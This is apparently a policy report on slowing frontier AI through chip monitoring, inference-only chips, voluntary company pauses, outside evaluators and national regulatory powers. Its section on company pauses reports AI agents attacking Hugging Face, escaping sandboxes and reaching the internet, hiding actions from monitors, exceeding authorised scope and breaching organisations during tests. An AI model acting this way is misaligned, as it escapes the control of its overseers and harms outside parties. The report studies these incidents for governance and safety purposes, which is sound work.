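Four missed data centres are weak evidence for a precise boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues similarly expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

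Better training methods also set back the search for hidden chips more than any other task. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100s today and the computation required falls by two-thirds every year, the same run would need about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. Inspectors can keep watching the chips they already monitor, whatever the threshold, although they will have more chips to cover and the work will cost more. Unknown data centres become harder to find, because the sites that matter are smaller and far more buildings could contain one.

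Several proposals would start regulating clusters at sizes too small for satellites to find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the processing speed at which each would start. Miotti and his co-authors would require a licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, equivalent to about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed, and ban clusters from the equivalent of about 10,000. Aguirre would require a licence from 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s, and ban clusters from about 100,000. Enforcing the bans against a secret project is much more realistic than enforcing the licences.

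If governments track every new chip reliably, they need only one thorough search for old ones, at the start, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. This is also a reason to count chips before any agreement exists, since the stock is growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that even during a pause that both sides respect, a growing stock lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner.

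### Checking what monitored chips do

Once chips are in a declared facility, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted inference. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every GPU in a training run has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate would therefore make large-scale training difficult. Inspectors could also detect such training from unusual network traffic.

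Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that combine several checks. Inspectors would have continuing access to the building. Tamper-proof cameras would watch the equipment, and instruments outside the chips would measure power and network traffic. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to see whether it produced the result the owner reported. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off and make sure they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the task solvable mainly because a complete shutdown always works, but a shutdown would also stop the existing AI that the policy is meant to keep running.

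Ideally, the chips would report how they are being used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes mechanisms that could prove how much computation a job used without exposing the job itself. Current chips have only limited security features. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips within another one or two years. Until then, they want inspectors on site.

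*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a capable model can do AI research while only running inference, so some forbidden work doesn't look like a large training run. To stop such research, inspectors would need to know what people are asking the model to do, which is much more intrusive than knowing that the chips are running inference. The paper also warns that chip monitoring can't prevent a secret data centre from developing better methods and using them for its own training. Hidden chips can therefore undermine even perfect monitoring of the declared ones.

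### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing that governments stop companies from making training-capable chips, rather than monitor them indefinitely. Factories would produce inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The researchers call this a "hardwired pause". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who founded the group Evitable, similarly argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

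Holliday, a philosopher and one of the paper's co-authors, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Neither people nor AI systems could practically use even a large number of these chips to train a successor to today's models. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models. The strictest version builds one approved model, including its parameters, into the circuit, which leaves nothing for training to adjust.

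Under the plan, governments would first halt production of training-capable chips, then find and register the existing ones. Inspectors would check that those chips weren't training frontier models while factories increased production of the replacements. Governments would then phase out the old chips so nobody could use them to restart the race. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would allow some "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

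Chips designed for inference have worked well before. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), announced in 2016, delivered 30 times the inference performance per watt of GPUs at the time, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). But Google was already developing a training version, which it put into service a year later, and today's TPUs do both jobs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends them for steady, high-volume inference and also lists them as an alternative to GPUs for frontier training. A chip that companies buy for inference may therefore still be able to train models, and so fail the pause's inference-only requirement. Inspectors would have to check both the design and the factory to be sure that manufacturers hadn't left the training functions in.

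Chips with a built-in model exist, but they're a poor investment while a better model appears every few months. During a pause, owners could expect to use such a chip for years, which would give them a commercial reason to accept the replacement.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at the Stargate data centre in Texas. He argues that anyone who cheated by trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

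This is a much easier target for inspectors than the one in the MIRI treaty. If 100,000 chips ran for four months at the speed and utilisation of the 16-chip example, they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's ban threshold. The real total is probably higher, since newer chips are faster than the H100. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

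But the ten-year claim depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. If the computation required fell to a third every year, after ten years it would have shrunk by a factor of about 59,000. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then need about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 12 days. Even if the pause slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, after ten years a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could match that run in about seven months. Reproducing Astra would do limited harm if Astra were an approved model that anyone could use, and a more capable model would take more computation. Still, a ten-year pause seems plausible only if progress slows a great deal and the initial search misses very few chips.

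Phasing out old chips doesn't solve that last problem, because governments can only phase out chips they know about. The researchers list an incomplete census of chips among the things that could end a pause early. They also require strict monitoring of factories. They study only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can be confident that the other is pausing too. Fithian thinks that other countries could slow an unwilling superpower considerably by controlling supplies, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. Holliday believes the hardest part may be political will.

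### Secrets, surveillance and power

Monitoring on this scale is intrusive. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run above the reporting threshold would have to let inspectors see all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run at the facility. The draft forbids them to take data or storage devices away and requires a log of what they look at, but they could still remember useful ideas. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and governments would worry more because military and intelligence agencies also use AI.

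Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance can also make a state less secure. Their main answer is for states to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and to build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, for computations that keep each side's information private. This centre could, for example, repeat part of a declared training run and tell the other side only whether the result matched. Neither side's inspectors would need to read the code, but both sides would have to trust the shared centre's machines, so they would need to examine its hardware and software before anyone sent secrets there.

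This design is meant to work under unfavourable conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that methods may improve rapidly, and that states will use AI for secret work. Even so, they think that states, which they say couldn't verify rules about computation in data centres today, could do so after five years of serious effort. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s now would need only about 40 by then. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology now, even though they aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

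Privacy-preserving hardware reduces what inspectors learn, but somebody still decides which models to approve and when to switch off a data centre. Consolidating chips in declared facilities makes that power easier to use. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that states could surveil and disable the chips more easily there, but a government could use the same arrangement against a company or a group of researchers it disliked. They admit that a repressive state could misuse elements of their treaty, and they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if there were no limit. This argument is much stronger for readers who expect superintelligence soon.

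Market power is a concern whatever one's view of superintelligence. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. The hardwired pause could make this worse, because customers can't easily switch to a competitor if factories build one company's model into chips that last for years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday themselves warn that the developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevent it. Fist and colleagues go further and would avoid creating any regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

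The monitoring may also become more intrusive the longer it lasts. If methods improved threefold a year and inspectors lowered the 16-chip limit to keep up, the limit would fall below the power of a single H100 within three years and eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

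## Limits that AI companies set themselves

An AI company can halt its own training run in an afternoon, without a treaty, a new law, or inspectors to find its chips. During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. How useful such a limit is depends on what triggers it, who decides, how much work stops, whether outsiders can check, and what has to happen before the work restarts.

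### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on safety roadmaps and on risk reports that the company writes about itself.

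The change avoids handing the lead to a less careful company, but the exception covers the case in which a pledge would matter. A company is most tempted to cut its safety work short when a rival is close behind, and the new policy leaves it free to carry on in that situation. A company with a comfortable lead can wait without a pledge.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the stops later that year followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause didn't keep the model off the market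 for long.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Some escaped through previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would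 detect.

OpenAI alone judged that this was enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had published weaknesses they found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

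OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Like any limit that starts at release, this one still let the company use the model internally.

Anthropic's first halt of the year also concerned security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

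Anthropic describes only one of these decisions as purely precautionary, the postponement of its next model's pretraining until January. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to safety-related projects. UA.News reports in *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* that Anthropic has also begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January. It has also postponed the launch of some models and the full internal deployment of an advanced one, according to UA.News.

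| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Plans to release GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models, for 11 days | Security tests that used AI agents |
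| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Availability of earlier models |
| Anthropic, summer | Security concerns, after breaches during tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks; external cyber evaluations | Training in lower-risk environments |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research runs and existing products |

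In each case the company itself decided what to stop, and it needed nobody's permission to start again.

A pause also sets progress back by less than its full length. Amodei admits that Anthropic's smaller research runs will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. If methods improve threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12% less computation for the same result than one that starts on time. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold, it needs about 38% less. Anthropic's own methods may improve more slowly while its researchers work on safety, but delaying one large run is a much milder limit than stopping capability research.

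### What embedded evaluators can do

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step answer to the problem of checking. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the steps are placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement that includes China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, while Trump rejected a slowdown. Anthropic could begin only the first step by itself.

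An embedded evaluator is an outside expert with employee-level access who checks safety inside an AI company. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have less independence. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval before it publishes.

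METR used to have much weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but redacted nothing. Reviewers with limited access can still be blunt. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about the risk from AI-driven research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence either way.

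With its new access, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. As a result, readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

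*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the findings mean Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Under the terms Anthropic has announced, an evaluator can publish a view like this but can't make the company act on it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work alongside a bank's staff. Unlike METR, which can only tell the public, those officials report to an authority that can penalise the bank.

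Evaluators could still make a voluntary pause much more credible. An evaluator with access to the records of Anthropic's clusters could confirm that pretraining hadn't started, or that nobody had used a new model for capability research during the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computation and training as commercially sensitive, so evaluators might see the records but publish only their conclusions. That would probably be enough for a simple question, such as whether a run has begun.

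The companies have other ways to influence their evaluators. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions. But it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

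One idea in those talks was to bar evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. This would protect trade secrets but also prevent one team from checking both sides of a joint slowdown.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. Evaluators can also depend on the companies for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic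 says pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers them good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

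Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. It contains four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but no instructions for how the evaluations should work. Trump calls it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The reported measures concern internal controls and outside scrutiny, and a company could adopt all of them while training models as fast as before.

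### Rivals, investors and motives

Critics disagree about why voluntary limits fail. Some think companies abandon restraint because it costs them too much. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the AI industry with the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for new DNA technologies. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Investors expecting returns from a stock-market listing add to the pressure.

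Others suspect that the companies profit from appearing cautious. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. New products kept appearing, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may explain little of the rise.

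In the same post, the blogger notes in Anthropic's favour that the company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and had listed slower progress among the risks to its business. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something. A stock-market listing can therefore make a company's claims about a delay more credible, though it also raises the cost of a long delay.

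David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, saying it was using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Axios noted that Amodei's June proposals were likely to revive the accusation that strict rules would lock in the company's dominance. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion can afford testing and waiting periods more easily than a challenger can. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees that this is capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas the public is following the debate about AI and largely distrusts the industry.

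Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. His best example is Mythos, which the company held back from February to June. He says this lost it much of a several-month lead. He also argues that good practices spread because job candidates ask for them, but he accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", so he wants a federal law. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they too want common rules.

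Both criticisms may be correct. A company loses little by delaying for a few weeks and earns good publicity, but it could lose its competitive position if it delayed for a year. Companies with these incentives would pause briefly and ask for rules that bind everyone, as they have done. However, a sincere company with reckless rivals would do the same, so this behavior is weak evidence of companies' motives.

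No company has yet held a limit for long enough to lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI continued its September pause while a rival moved ahead, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, but the pause lasted only 11 days. The longest delay to training, Anthropic's, is due to last weeks. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how he would know when that point had come. The promise also fits poorly with Anthropic's policy, which no longer requires a pause when competitors are close.

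### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies could avoid falling behind each other if they all slowed together, but competition law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for any reason, even if others happen to do so at the same time, but competitors that agree to delay are jointly restricting what they offer customers.

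Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Laboratories that agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous would make a similar argument.

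EU competition law also covers agreements about the pace of technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. AI laboratories would claim that their agreement prevented harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement withheld a public benefit. EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the loss of competition, but few companies would want to rely on that exemption without knowing whether a court would accept it.

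Shared safety tests and exchanges of information about attacks are easier to defend under competition law, as long as each company still makes its own decisions about training and release. A joint limit on capability or an agreed start date for the next training run would be much harder to justify. Even a public offer to slow down if competitors do the same could attract a regulator's attention as an invitation to collude.

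Governments can remove most of this antitrust risk. Congress could exempt a specified agreement from the antitrust laws, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to the industry standards OpenAI prefers than to the legislation Anthropic wants.

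## What national governments and the EU could enforce

A government can impose limits on a developer that doesn't want them, which a voluntary pledge cannot do. But most of the powers governments hold today govern who may use a finished model, where, and on what conditions, and hardly any officials can order a company to stop training one.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can remove a model from the market. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. The other model, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and few customers could use it. Anthropic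 cut off every customer instead of sorting them by nationality, which would have been hard because many businesses had built the models into software that sends requests automatically. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security reports that the department had fairly regularly sent these letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

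Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal powers in the letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when it sees a risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anyone who wilfully breaks the controls risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

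The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5's users the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

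The controls lasted 18 days. DW reports that in late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and that it lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with officials. Lutnick's letter withdrawing the licence requirement is dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers began to regain access the next day.

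The enforcement was fast and effective, but Anthropic had no hearing and no published standard to meet. Its earlier cooperation with US officials, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, didn't protect it either. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

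The legal basis is also open to challenge. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether access to a model counts as an export. Customers send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, while the model stays where it is. The department could call each answer an export, but its letter restricted the models, and it has previously taken the view that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. The essay suggests that the department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual grounds for suing an agency, so a company in Anthropic's position would struggle to get a court to decide the question.

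Even if the order was lawful, the same power would be a poor way to limit capability. The controls apply only when technology reaches foreigners, so a company could train a far more capable model and let its American staff use it. Cutting off foreign employees' access would hurt a laboratory that relies on them, but it wouldn't make the training illegal.

### What the European Commission can withdraw

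The European Union has the process that Anthropic found the US government lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

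The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for deeper access, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses these demands or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

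EU enforcement is slower than an American export order. The Commission has to give its reasons and hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so nobody yet knows how readily it will use them against a large American developer.

National authorities in Europe have acted faster under older laws. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on the Chinese service DeepSeek, within days of asking the company what it did with users' data. Both orders enforced data protection law and did not concern the models' capability.

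The AI Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends, but it doesn't need permission to continue. It can also decide not to sell in Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a model that handles images as well as text and blamed unpredictable European regulation. The Commission's main threat is the loss of a large market, which matters less to a company that thinks its next model will give it a decisive lead.

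### China's approval before launch

China requires approval before the public can use a model. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, that covers nearly every public chatbot. Officials can order an unapproved service to close and impose further penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. In 2024, officials in Chongqing ordered a local company to stop offering an unregistered service based on ChatGPT.

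This gives Chinese regulators a more routine power over release than American or European regulators have. But the assessment mostly covers what a model will say, especially about politics, so an obedient model can pass even if it is very good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

Chinese officials have informal ways to influence AI training. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The aim was to favour Chinese suppliers, but a government that can tell companies which chips to buy could probably also tell them to postpone a training run. Outsiders would have trouble confirming that it had.

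### American states and disclosure

In the United States, the laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws, and they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which few other laws require. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

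New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, which would have been the state's clearest power to keep a model off the market.

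These fines are small for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The laws are more useful for producing evidence. If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, prosecutors and injured customers can cite the specific commitments it broke. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered an incentive instead. Developers could choose to have their models certified by private bodies approved by the state, and certification would give them a defence against some lawsuits.

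In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But states may become more ambitious in regulating AI after the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Who can stop a training run

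| Authority | Power over release | Power over training | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Can bar foreign users at once | No clear power over domestic training; can restrict foreign staff and chip exports | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Receives early notice of large models but doesn't license their training | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
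| Cyberspace Administration of China | Must approve public services before launch | No formal licence for private research; informal pressure on companies | Closure of the service, with further penalties under other laws |
| California and New York | No general power to block a release | None; developers report on risks | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeated violations in New York |

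No federal statute expressly lets an American official halt a domestic training run because the model would be too capable. The nearest precedent is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Regulators have interfered with training when a company used data unlawfully. In August 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court, Musk's company X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train its model Grok. The US Federal Trade Commission went further in 2021 and made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. So a state can compel a company to destroy a model, but a frontier developer could satisfy either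 regulator by training an equally capable model on other data.

### Land and electricity

Governments that can't regulate training directly can restrict the buildings and power supplies it needs. Local authorities already decide where data centres may go, and grid operators decide when they can connect. A 2025 Texas law requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Texas passed the law to prevent blackouts, and it applies whether the electricity is used to train a model, run a chatbot or mine Bitcoin. Officials could use the same equipment to shut down a data centre because of what its chips were computing, but they would need a different law to authorise that.

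Refusing new grid connections or permits can slow the growth of computing power, though construction may move elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and didn't resume until 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which has since become one of the largest data-centre hubs in the region. A state or city that refuses a data centre on AI safety grounds would probably also see it built elsewhere.

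American communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections and approved about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters want less capable AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 25 March, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade one. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 MW if they have liquid cooling or can supply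 at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers.

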